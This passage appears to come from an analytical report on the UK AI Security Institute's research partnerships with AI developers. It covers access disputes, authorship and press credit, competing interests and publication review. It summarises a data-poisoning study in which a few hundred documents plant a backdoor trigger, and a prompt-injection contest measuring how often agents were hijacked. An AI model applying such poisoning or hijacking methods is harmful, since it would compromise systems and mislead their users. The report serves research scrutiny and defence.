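On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without AISI having tested it. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, describes this as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests, and cites a Financial Times report that similar American organisations did get access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was one of the outside testers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) cites METR's findings in assessing how much the model could speed up AI research.

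On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

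On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. According to Butcher's (2026) summary of the report in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the reversal behind the scenes.

The two reports are 17 days apart, but 40 days passed between the release of Mythos 5.1 and the news of the reversal. The gap in access may have been longer than 40 days, since a pre-release test would have had to happen in August or earlier. The gap's end date is just as uncertain, because the Telegraph's report shows when the policy change became public, not when a company next gave AISI a model. AISI clearly had access again by the time it finished its December report on monitoring, for which it tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2.

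The companies' statements fill few of these gaps. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico and OpenAI to Bloomberg, and neither immediately answered Reuters' questions about the reversal, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The most informative statement is in Anthropic's announcement of Mythos 5.1, which Stan quotes. It said that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that Anthropic was working with the US government to extend access to others, including international partners. This suggests that the government had a say in who received the model, but not that it had specifically told Anthropic to exclude AISI. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that AISI did not have access.

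Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" the companies to stop sharing and that Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 as a result, but Stan and The Straits Times describe a request. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 three weeks before anyone reported that request, so the request can explain the restriction only if it was made privately much earlier. The official's remark about a standing policy makes that plausible. Butcher also lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose models AISI could test again, although the September reports named only OpenAI and Anthropic.

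It is unclear whether OpenAI withheld anything. On 22 September, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treats these as the models covered by the request and says this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. But Politico had reported only that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, and the models were already public when its story appeared.

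### Which joint papers a stop would halt

A stop like this one would barely have affected the four existing joint papers. The debate paper is mathematical, and the position paper relies on its authors' judgement and on published research. The poisoning study used models that the team trained itself or that were already available. The contest could have gone ahead with models already on sale, though the organisers might have had to leave out the newest ones.

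The papers most at risk would be those that AISI and the companies have not yet published, such as a study of how an unreleased model's reasoning changes during training. AISI's agreement with Google DeepMind lists monitoring written reasoning as a research topic, and some of that work may need access to unreleased models. AISI's own evaluations are at greater risk, because a test meant to inform a model's release no longer serves that purpose once the model is out, while a paper about a general weakness of language models can be delayed by 40 days.

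Waiting for the public version does not fully solve the problem. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released for general use on the same day, is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards. AISI could have tested it as an ordinary customer, but the safeguards block many of the requests a tester would make in biology and computer security. The results would therefore partly measure the safeguards rather than the underlying model's abilities.

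In June 2026, the US government temporarily barred foreign users from Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. A similar rule for OpenAI's fine-tuning service would have ended the experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though OpenAI was not a partner in the study. If the government had also stopped American companies from lending staff time and computers to a foreign agency, AISI would have had to move the main experiment to a machine such as Isambard-AI and run it without Anthropic's researchers. The Pythia and Llama experiments could have continued, because the team already had the parameters of both models.

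## Author order, press credit and competing interests

Anthropic's researchers ran the poisoning study's main experiment, probably on the company's own computers, but AISI staff have the most prominent places in the paper's author list.

Listing the main author first and senior supervisors last is only a custom. Medical journals regulate authorship closely, and many follow the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Even so, ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* leaves the order to the authors and accepts that teams use different criteria. The order still matters to the people involved. *Authorship*, a guide for researchers, lists first, second, last and corresponding author among the roles that can help a career. The corresponding author is the person readers should write to. For a preprint, that may mean little more than an email address,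 but the job usually goes to someone who knows the whole project.

Large teams often add their own labels. Souly and colleagues mark four people as "core contributors" and four as "senior advisors", terms that have no standard definition.

| Employer | Authors | Core contributors | Senior advisors | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute | 6 | Ed Chapman | Chris Hicks | 4 |
| AISI | 4 | Alexandra Souly, Xander Davies | Yarin Gal, Robert Kirk | 0 |
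| Anthropic | 3 | Javier Rando | Nicholas Carlini | 1 |

Fewer than a third of the 13 authors are from AISI, but they hold half of the labelled roles. Souly is the first author and Kirk the last, and they are the two corresponding authors, with DSIT email addresses. Kirk led the writing. All the authors contributed to it, and Rando contributed more than most.

The labels are a poor guide to what individuals did. Kirk is labelled a "senior advisor" but led the project jointly with Davies and also led the writing. The four Turing researchers without a label helped with the design and analysis and ran experiments for the appendices.

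Judging by the author list, this looks like an AISI paper with two partners, but many people who read about it in the news would have thought it was Anthropic's.

### One study, three announcements

The partners announced the paper by Souly and colleagues separately, and each put itself first. Anthropic described "a collaboration between" its own Alignment Science team, AISI's Safeguards team and the Turing Institute. The AI Security Institute called it "our work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute". Davies and Gal also belong to OATML, a research group at Oxford. They announced the paper on the group's website as joint work, naming OATML first, then Anthropic and AISI.

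None of this wording is misleading, but Anthropic's opening sentence was the easiest to shorten. OODA Loop reprinted it in *Researchers find just 250 malicious documents can leave LLMs vulnerable to backdoors*. The sentence names the two British institutes as partners in a joint study, then continues "we found that as few as 250 malicious documents" can plant a backdoor. Without its first half, it credits Anthropic with the discovery. The Oxford post has almost the same text, but uses "joint work" as the subject instead of "we".

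The posts also differed in how much detail they gave journalists. AISI's was about 250 words long, had no charts, and referred readers to the paper or Anthropic's website for more. Oxford linked to Anthropic's "full accompanying blog post". Only Anthropic published an account more detailed than a summary but less technical than the paper, with charts of the results, a sample poisoned document, examples of the gibberish and a discussion of whether the findings would help attackers.

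### Nine headlines

Of nine headlines from English-language news pages, four credited Anthropic alone: The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*, InfoQ's *Anthropic Finds LLMs Can Be Poisoned Using Small Number of Documents*, PC Gamer's *Anthropic reveals that as few as '250 malicious documents' are all it takes*, and TechRadar's, which begins *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* and ends "Anthropic warns".

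Another four named no organisation: The Independent's *ChatGPT and other AI models can be ‘poisoned’ to spew gibberish*, Engadget's *Researchers find just 250 malicious documents can leave LLMs vulnerable to backdoors*, Techzine's *Small amount of poisoned data can influence AI models* and heise online's *Data Poison in LLMs*. The ninth, Nolan's (2025) Fortune newsletter *A small amount of bad data can ‘poison’ even the largest AI*, credited "researchers" in the headline and "a new Anthropic study" in the introduction.

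None of the nine headlines mentioned AISI or the Turing Institute, so people who read only the headlines would not have learned that a government body took part.

The articles were more accurate than the headlines, and all nine named the three partners. The Independent, heise online and Futurism put AISI first, while Techzine credited researchers from all three partners in its opening sentence. Engadget, despite its neutral headline, wrote that Anthropic had "released a report" and mentioned its partners only at the end. InfoQ gave Anthropic the most credit, writing that it had performed the study "in cooperation with" the others and attributing to "Anthropic's paper" a sentence that comes from the company's blog post.

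The headline wording "Anthropic finds" is accurate but incomplete. Rando, an Anthropic employee, trained the 72 models behind the figure of 250 documents, but the idea for the experiment came from the Turing Institute and AISI, and AISI led the writing.

### Why Anthropic got the headlines

A great many programmers read Anthropic's blog post. The user meetpateltech linked to it on the discussion site Hacker News under the title *A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size*, and the link had 1,015 points after 22 hours. InfoQ then quoted Hacker News readers on "the Anthropic study", so some of the coverage responded to the post and the discussion it had started.

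Anthropic is also better known than the UK AI Security Institute. PC Gamer introduced the company as "Claude-creator Anthropic", which helps general readers see why the news matters. The institute's name would have needed more explanation than a headline has room for.

Another possibility is that AISI gave reporters little to quote. The Independent, Fortune, Engadget, InfoQ and PC Gamer all included quotations, but none from AISI. Two quoted researchers from the Turing Institute, and both had "researchers warn" in the headline. Two cases are too few to establish a link, but an editor with a quotation from an outside scientist has less reason to attribute the finding to a company.

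The choice of spokesperson also affected which risks reached the public. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Turing Institute told Nolan that an attacker might make a model less helpful to particular groups, which the model would identify from their language or interests. Mavroudis pointed out that people soon notice when a model stops responding, but may not notice when it becomes slightly worse for some users. Anthropic's post does not mention this danger.

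Articles that gave AISI better credit were not always more accurate. The Independent named AISI first but mentioned ChatGPT in a headline about gibberish, although the team had tested the gibberish attack only on models it had trained itself. Nolan wrote that the attack affected "the largest models on the market", but the largest model in the main experiment had 13 billion parameters.

The nine headlines found in a search are not a representative sample. They don't show how many people read each article or why an editor chose a particular wording, and some outlets may have copied others. All nine concern one study, so they are not evidence that companies generally get the credit for joint work. There is no sign that Anthropic tried to take the credit, since its post named both partners. A fairer test of name recognition would be a joint paper for which AISI published the longest and most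 quotable account.

### A ranking written partly by the companies it ranks

The poisoning study did not test Claude, so no result would have made Anthropic's product look better than a rival's. The prompt-injection contest raises more concern about competing interests because it ranked models sold by some of the authors' employers.

The contest's overall success rate of about 3 per cent depends on what counts as an attempt. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They could try an attack, watch what the agent did and decide whether to submit the result for judging. They made about 272,000 attempts and submitted 67,634 results. Dziemian and colleagues divided the 8,648 successes by all the attempts. Dividing by the submissions would give almost 13 per cent. The lower figure is a better measure of how often an attack fails, but it falls if participants test many rough drafts.

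Hijacking attempts succeeded most often against agents that use software tools (4.8 per cent), followed by agents that operate a computer through its screen (3.1 per cent) and coding agents (2.5 per cent). The organisers built the coding scenarios from records of real coding sessions. They suspect that these scenarios looked more like developers' safety training material, which would have made the models more careful.

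More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 (from the Chinese company Moonshot) both score about 85 per cent on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 per cent against Kimi. Across the contest, the correlation between science scores and attack success rates was weak (r = −0.31) and could easily have arisen by chance. Success rates depended more on the developer. Anthropic's three models all had low rates: 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0 for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3 for Haiku 4.5.

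The most and least robust models differed on every measure, though by very different amounts.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | about 12,000 | about 19,600 |
| Successful attempts | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Success with agents that use software tools | 0.6% | 8.9% |
| Success with agents that operate a computer | 1.1% | 16.2% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
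| Success of 2,679 selected attacks in a later rerun | 2.5% | 45% |

The overall success rates suggest that Claude was 17 times as robust. But determined attackers still broke it in more than a third of the scenarios, so for someone who fears a persistent attacker the gap is closer to threefold. (The count leaves out four scenarios from a trial round.)

For the rerun, the organisers selected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario and tried them on all the models. This makes the robust models look more robust than they are, because most of the selected attacks were developed against weaker ones. Comparing transfer in each direction is more informative. The 44 selected attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on the other models, while those that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL never worked on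 Opus.

### Who had a stake in the result

A competing interest is a stake that could influence an author's judgement, whether or not it does. Seventeen of the 31 authors worked for Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic, which made six of the 13 models. Anthropic proposed the contest, and its models ranked as the most robust family. Google had no author on the paper and is not listed among the companies that helped design the scenarios. Its Gemini 2.5 Pro came last.

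Though that result looks bad, the others do not suggest that companies gained an advantage by taking part. Meta had the most authors, and two of them had helped to train its entry, SecAlign-70B, specifically to resist prompt injection. Yet it belonged to the open-weight group, which was generally less robust. Amazon helped to design the scenarios, but 51 per cent of the selected attacks worked on its Nova 1 Premier. xAI had no author, and its Grok 4 did about as well as OpenAI's models. The organisers also tested Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro in the rerun and reported a large improvement, with attacks succeeding 16 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for its predecessor.

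Gray Swan had its own interests. It makes an automated attack tool called Shade, which Anthropic used to evaluate Claude Opus 4.5. Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's two senior authors, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The author list does not show this connection, and neither does the order of names, because the paper lists the 22 authors from outside Gray Swan alphabetically.

### What the safeguards covered

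The organisers made favouritism harder by giving the models random names, different for each participant, and listing them alphabetically under those names, so the default model was effectively random too. An experienced attacker might still have recognised a model by its style. Most models had between 130 and 160 different attackers, and the number of attackers had no clear relation to the success rate.

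In 39 of the 41 scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, which left little room for opinion. A language model judged whether the agent's answer had concealed the attack, so that judgement was more subjective. The model saw the conversation without the attacker's text, and the organisers took the pass mark from earlier contests instead of adjusting it to these results.

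The published figures make it possible to estimate how much of the gap depends on the softer judgement. The success rate is roughly

(share of attempts in which the agent acted) × (share of those in which its answer hid the attack).

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the product of the two shares is 0.16 × 0.53 ≈ 0.085, which matches the reported 8.5 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.5, the second share was 0.237, so the first must have been about 0.005 / 0.237 ≈ 0.02. Gemini therefore carried out the harmful action seven or eight times as often as Claude and, when it did, concealed it a little over twice as often. Most of the difference comes from the first share, which a program checked, so a biased judge could not have produced it.

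These safeguards did not cover the choice of scenarios, which came before any attack. Companies with models in the contest advised on the scenarios, and the contribution statement does not record when they did or what changed as a result. A developer could in principle steer a contest towards tasks its model handles well. The mix of scenarios did affect some comparisons. Dziemian and colleagues say that Gemini would still have come last without the computer-operating scenarios, but by a much smaller margin. The mix does not explain the gap between Gemini and Opus, which came first, because attacks succeeded about 15 times as often on Gemini in both the software-tool and the computer-operating scenarios.

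The organisers also turned off step-by-step reasoning for most models, to be fair to those that lack it, but left it on for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The only direct evidence of the effect comes from Kimi K2, on which the selected attacks worked 30 per cent of the time with reasoning and 35 per cent without. If reasoning also helps other models resist attacks, the difference in settings doesn't explain why Gemini, which had reasoning on, finished last and Opus, which had it off, came first. The difference matters more in the middle of the ranking, where a few percentage points could change the order.

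Three models that cannot process images were tested in only 29 scenarios, and GPT-5.1 was added for the second main round. The organisers asked companies to switch off any separate filters that screen for attacks. The ranking therefore covers the models alone, and a company that relies heavily on filters may sell a safer product than its position suggests.

Chance played a part too, because the organisers normally ran each attack only once. When they repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, but many did not. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

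The evidence gives no good reason to think that Anthropic's role produced Claude's result. But readers have to work this out from details scattered through the paper, because its contribution statement doesn't discuss the authors' interests.

### What a medical journal would have asked

Medical journals have dealt with company-sponsored research for decades. ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* requires authors to declare any relationship that might bias their work or appear to, including employment and share ownership. Authors must also describe the sponsors' role in the study design, analysis and writing, and say whether anyone restricted publication. Deliberately leaving out a relationship counts as misconduct.

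The disclosure form also covers relationships over the past 36 months, according to *Declaration of competing interests*, guidance from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE). This matters for research involving AISI because people move between the institute and the companies, and a current affiliation does not show where someone worked a year earlier. EASE adds that declaring an interest does not imply bias.

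The two experimental papers meet part of this standard. Both name the authors' employers on the first page and describe who did what. Souly and colleagues list each person's contribution, which is more useful than the contest paper's single paragraph about organisations. They also thank the British government for its support and name the public computers they used.

The acknowledgements do not mention what Anthropic paid for. ICMJE wants authors to separate direct funding of a study from an employer's support for someone's time, and by that standard the paper should have stated who paid to train the 72 models. Dziemian and colleagues name AISI and "frontier labs" as sponsors, but their account of the contest does not list how much each contributed. Neither paper mentions shareholdings in its contribution statement or acknowledgements, although employees of AI companies often own shares.

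In January 2026, ICMJE (2026) added a rule on data access for collaborations between academic and non-academic institutions. At least one academic author should have accessed the primary data and be able to take part in the analysis. The reasoning applies equally to a government body such as AISI working with a company. The contest would meet this standard because AISI received the full data. The poisoning study's contribution statement shows who ran the main experiment but not whether anyone outside Anthropic had access to its raw results.

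The medical rules apply only to journals that adopt them, and a preprint has no editor to enforce them. They also don't require authors to state their most important interest prominently, so it can end up in small print.

The competing-interests statement in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what the contest paper needed. RAND, an American research institute, published this security agenda with several partners in July 2026. The statement discloses that three of the 12 authors work for Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for developers and governments, and that two of the three founded it and own shares. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for supervising AI agents. The statement also identifies the recommendations that could bring each company more business and explains that Irregular's staff helped to design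 the interviews and workshop behind the rankings.

This information helps readers identify rankings that Irregular's interests may have influenced. Standards for testing AI security, which Irregular could use to sell its services, ranked second among the most cost-effective priorities. Methods for auditing AI companies ranked seventh among the most important. These placements do not prove that Irregular influenced the rankings.

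RAND also gave independent reviewers the disclosure before they read the paper. It asked them whether the method could have favoured the authors with a stake, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. But the disclosure omits the author from Palo Alto Networks, a large security company that might also profit from more spending on AI security.

A similar statement for the contest would have taken a paragraph or two. It would have given Anthropic's proposal alongside Claude's result, listed the authors whose employers had models in the ranking, mentioned Shade, and disclosed Kolter's seat on OpenAI's board. It would also have disclosed that AISI helped pay for the contest and depends on the goodwill of the participating companies for access to their unreleased models.

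## Review before publication and checking afterwards

Even a complete statement of interests would not show whether a company had changed a paper before its release. Prepublication review, the right or practice of reading a partner's paper early and asking for changes, can range from a courtesy to a veto.

### Four powers over a paper

A partner may be able to read a paper before release, redact parts of it, delay it or stop it.

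Reading a draft is the mildest of these powers and often improves the paper. A company's engineers can correct a wrong description of their model, and a developer who hears early about a security flaw can fix it before attackers learn of it. Several partners, including OpenAI and AISI, commented on the text of the prompt-injection paper by Dziemian and colleagues. But authors may soften a finding to keep a partner happy, and nobody can detect this from the final version.

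Letting a company redact only customers' data or instructions for an attack does little harm to most papers, but letting it redact anything confidential can do far more, because every test result is confidential until someone publishes it.

Delaying publication does the most harm to papers that test a particular model, because their results become less useful once a successor is released. A company that can extend a delay indefinitely can in effect block the paper.

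If a partner blocks only unfavourable results, the published papers together give too favourable a picture, even if each one is accurate.

A company can do any of this without a contract if its employees are co-authors. By convention, all authors approve the final version of a paper, so any of them can delay it by withholding approval. The others could remove that person's work and publish the rest, but for the poisoning study this would have meant giving up the main experiment, which Anthropic's Javier Rando ran. Company researchers also usually need their employer's permission to publish. AISI's authors work for the government, which could presumably have stopped the paper too.

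### What the government's agreements leave out

The British government has published memoranda of understanding with three developers. None of them has any terms on reviewing, redacting, delaying or stopping papers.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the earliest memorandum in February 2025. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is mostly about public services, science and the economy. Its one sentence on AISI provides for the institute and Anthropic to continue their research on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The poisoning study came out eight months after the signing.

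OpenAI's version is more tentative. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (July 2025), the company's partnership with AISI "may" grow to include a programme for sharing technical information and "exploring safety research collaborations".

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is the most formal of the three. It runs for 36 months and provides for joint research on AI safety, security and the resilience of society. It includes rules on personal data and government purchasing, but nothing on publication.

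All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. Because they leave any binding agreements between the parties untouched, it is hard to draw conclusions from the terms they omit. A company that lends AISI an unreleased model would normally want a confidentiality agreement. That agreement could include a right to review papers, and this right would not appear in the public memorandum.

AISI and Google DeepMind also have a separate memorandum on research, announced on the same day as the government's. Isaac and Larter write that it covers access to the company's models, data and ideas, as well as joint reports and publications, and AISI describes it similarly. Neither announcement mentions review, and the memorandum's text does not appear to be public. It is the most likely of these documents to contain terms for joint publications, since they are one of its stated purposes.

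The text of Microsoft's May 2026 agreement with AISI does not appear to be public either. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft lists research topics and promises to "share what we learn" as its partnerships progress. This promise concerns Microsoft's own reporting and leaves open what AISI may publish.

In March 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a member of Parliament that the "full details" of the agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were on the government's website, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a record of parliamentary questions. This is true of the three memoranda that the department signed, but it does not seem to be true of AISI's research memorandum with Google DeepMind or of any contracts for testing unreleased models.

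A freedom-of-information request might reveal the missing terms. It would now probably go to the Cabinet Office, because the government's page *AI Security Institute* places the institute there. The consultancy Valliance made an earlier request about the OpenAI memorandum. UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reports that the department replied that it had not run any trials under the memorandum. No published freedom-of-information release appears to cover the review of papers.

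AISI said in its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) that it aimed to publish "a select portion" of the results from its evaluations, the tests it runs on companies' models, and would restrict proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate the tests. It has since repeated that it cannot release all its results because they often contain sensitive material, and it gives the same reason for leaving some methods and objectives out of its research agenda.

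This policy covers proprietary information, so it protects companies' secrets as well as the state's. It does not specify who decides what is proprietary or whether a company may read the results before publication. AISI has no comparable public policy for papers it writes with company staff.

### Terms that are public

Two developers have disclosed more about their arrangements with outside evaluators. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR had received access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish, so the METR terms are a poor guide to what Anthropic generally asks of its partners.

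OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information, which sounds broader than Anthropic's narrow redactions. It can also ask for a delay, which an assessor can refuse but may find hard to refuse if it hopes to keep its access.

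These terms would protect a joint paper less. METR's staff reach their own conclusions about Anthropic, which then has limited powers over the report, whereas in a joint paper the company's employees help write the conclusions. Even a company that has given up its veto can tell its employees to withdraw, and the paper may then lose its main experiment.

Until these announcements, such terms were mostly secret. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individual contracts that the public rarely sees. Developers can also strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. Several co-authors worked for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they probably knew such contracts firsthand, and their employers would benefit from better ones.

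Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms for all audits. A company should have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. The public could receive a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator receive the full text. AISI and its partners could adapt this to joint papers by publishing, with each one, a short note on who reviewed the draft and whether anyone asked for deletions or a delay.

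### The observer at Meta

Such a note would still come from the partners. Meta allowed a more independent check on its studies of the 2020 US election, in which company employees and outside academics examined how Facebook and Instagram affected political attitudes. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison followed the project as an independent observer and published an assessment, "Independence by permission", in *Science* in 2023.

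The academics had stronger protection than any AISI has made public for its joint papers. They had the final say over the text, took no payment from Meta, and registered their analysis plans in advance, which made it harder for anyone to pick a convenient method after seeing the results. Meta had agreed not to block a paper because of its findings. Wagner considered the research rigorous and trustworthy.

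Even so, Wagner advised against using the project as a model for other collaborations. The academics were independent only because Meta permitted it. Meta's employees handled the raw data, and the academics relied on them to learn what data existed and how the platforms worked.

Researchers working with an AI developer can face the same difficulty, because they cannot ask for a measurement they don't know the company records. AISI's staff are probably better prepared than Meta's academics were, since some used to work for AI companies. But they would still depend on company colleagues in any study of how a current frontier model was trained. No independent observer appears to have published an account of any of the four joint papers.

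### What each team released

After publication, readers can check a paper only with the materials its authors provide. Souly and colleagues did not release the code or data for the poisoning study. In their ethics statement, they acknowledge that the paper might encourage attackers, but argue that it offers little practical help. The attacks were already in the literature, none of the experiments showed a backdoor surviving realistic safety training, and the researchers withheld code and data that might have made an attack easier. They conclude that the benefit of alerting defenders outweighs the risk.

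This is a good reason to withhold the harmful answers that the team collected for fine-tuning, but a weak reason to withhold the documents from the main experiment. The recipe for those documents is in the paper and needs only public text, a trigger and random tokens, so a competent programmer could make similar documents in an hour.

The ethics statement doesn't discuss the 72 trained models or the individual measurements behind the charts. The measurements would be of little use to an attacker, and the models would help defenders test ways of detecting backdoors, a line of research that Souly and colleagues recommend. Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons for secrecy, since the main experiment probably used the company's own training software, but the paper gives only safety reasons.

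Outsiders can still repeat parts of the study. The Pythia and Llama experiments used open models, and the paper describes the method in detail. Repeating the main experiment in full would be expensive, and a different result would be hard to interpret because it could come from the choice of training text, a difference in the software or a mistake by either team.

The prompt-injection contest's organisers released more to some groups than to others. Anyone can download the evaluation kit, which contains the scenarios and the scoring system, and use it to try new attacks on any model. Only 95 of the 8,648 successful attacks are public. All 95 succeeded against Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, and none worked on a closed model, so they are fairly safe to publish but almost useless for checking how the closed models ranked.

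Participating companies receive the attacks on their own models and on the open-weight models, and AISI and CAISI receive all of the attacks. The companies can use this data to repair weaknesses, which gives developers a reason to join such contests. Google is not among the listed partners, and it is unclear whether it received the attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came last.

The arrangement keeps working attacks away from criminals and rivals, but it also limits who can check the ranking. Anthropic can examine the attacks on Claude but not those on Gemini, so it cannot confirm the gap between the two models. Gray Swan, AISI and CAISI hold the complete data, and all three have authors on the paper. Other researchers can ask Gray Swan to run its benchmark of 2,679 selected attacks on a model. They can learn the model's score, but they have to trust Gray Swan's account of how the model got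 it.

The filtering study released the most of the three. O'Brien and colleagues linked to their models, their code, and two collections of their training text.

They withheld their "dataset of filtered pretraining data" out of caution. This phrase probably refers to the text that the filter removed, although it could also mean the text that remained. If the published collections are unfiltered, as their descriptions suggest, anyone could recover most of the removed text by running the published filter on them, which would take some computing time and little else.

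| Study | Public | Shared with selected partners | Withheld from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning study | Description of the method | Not stated | Code and data |
| Prompt-injection contest | Evaluation kit, 95 attacks on Qwen | Companies: attacks on their own and open-weight models. AISI and CAISI: all the data | Nearly all successful attacks |
| Filtering study | Code, models, training text | Not stated | "Filtered pretraining data" |

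The filtering team released far more than the poisoning team, probably because EleutherAI routinely publishes its models and no frontier developer's software was involved. Differences in danger explain this pattern less well, since biology that could help someone make a weapon is a more sensitive subject than a backdoor that produces gibberish. O'Brien and colleagues point out that their models are weaker than existing open ones and that they introduced no new attacks, but the poisoning team could have made much the same argument.

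Because the filtered models were released, Rosati and colleagues could download them and show that a different kind of attack undid much of the models' resistance. No outsider appears able to examine the 72 poisoned models in the same way.

### An error in a proof

Readers can check the debate paper's main evidence without released models or data because it is a proof published in full. Three university researchers used the proof to find an error in the main theorem.

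Brown-Cohen and colleagues use prime numbers to illustrate the problem they wanted to solve. Suppose two AI systems debate whether a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number has factors, but no known method finds them in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater can still claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ten ranges and assert that none contains a factor. At least one of these ten claims is false, but neither debater can tell which. In the older form of debate, the honest debater must pick one range to dispute, and will probably pick one without a factor and lose.

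An earlier solution, from 2024, was to make the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge. For a large computer program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece works, which gives up the main advantage of debate. The new protocol keeps the step-by-step splitting but gives the two sides different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is "yes". The prover gets a small starting reward if a random draw with that probability matches its answer.
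2. The prover splits the claim into a few smaller ones. It also declares whether the estimator's last probability was too high, too low or about right.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true together. A random draw from these probabilities settles which smaller claims count as true, and that determines the result for the larger claim.
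4. The prover gains if the result differs from the earlier probability in the direction it predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction. The estimator's gains and losses are the reverse.
5. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims, and the debate returns to step 2. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

In the prime-number example, suppose exactly one of the ten claims is false. The estimator can give each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. This is only 10 percentage points too low for the nine true claims. The error is large for the false one, but the prover cannot find it, so it gets very little reward. If the prover hides the flaw again by splitting one range into ten more, the error it can exploit shrinks to about 1 percentage point.

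The protocol must also protect an honest prover from a dishonest estimator, which might give false probabilities that agree with each other for several rounds. The rewards therefore grow each round, so that when the estimator eventually has to contradict either itself or the human judge, the prover gains more than it has lost so far.

### How stable an argument must be

An estimator can also attack a sound argument by casting a little doubt on many of its parts. The stability condition limits how much this can achieve. Suppose the answer to each smaller claim is wrong with a probability of at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with a probability of at most

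ρ × ε,

however the errors are related to one another. A small ρ means a robust argument.

The paper's example is a drug that two thirds of the published studies find effective. With 12 studies, eight are favourable, and the majority disappears if two of those eight turn out to be wrong. If two of the eight are wrong and chance decides which, each favourable study has a one-in-four chance of being wrong but the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ is 4.

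An argument with 12 steps that must all be right is more fragile. If exactly one randomly chosen step is wrong, each step has only a 1/12 chance of being wrong, but the conclusion always fails. Here ρ is 12. It can't be higher for 12 claims, because a conclusion can change only if at least one of the answers it depends on changes.

The protocol needs more computation when arguments are fragile. For a debate that splits claims d times, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. The estimator must keep a dishonest prover's extra gains well below this amount, and the paper's bound on the estimator's computation grows with the square of the precision it needs. With five levels of splitting, raising ρ from 4 to 12 therefore multiplies the bound by 3¹², or about 530,000.

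The number of smaller claims matters even more. If the prover splits each claim into q parts, the bound includes a factor of 2^(3q), because the estimator has to consider every combination of true and false answers. This factor is 64 for two parts and about 69 billion for 12. The analysis therefore assumes that q is small and fixed. This assumption is awkward because arguments are often robust when they draw on many separate pieces of evidence. These are upper limits, and training with real models might take far less computing, but the theorem alone does not show that the method is practical.

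### The mistake and its repair

The repair replaced conditional probabilities in the definition of stability with the probability of each claim on its own. A larger version of the drug example shows why this change matters.

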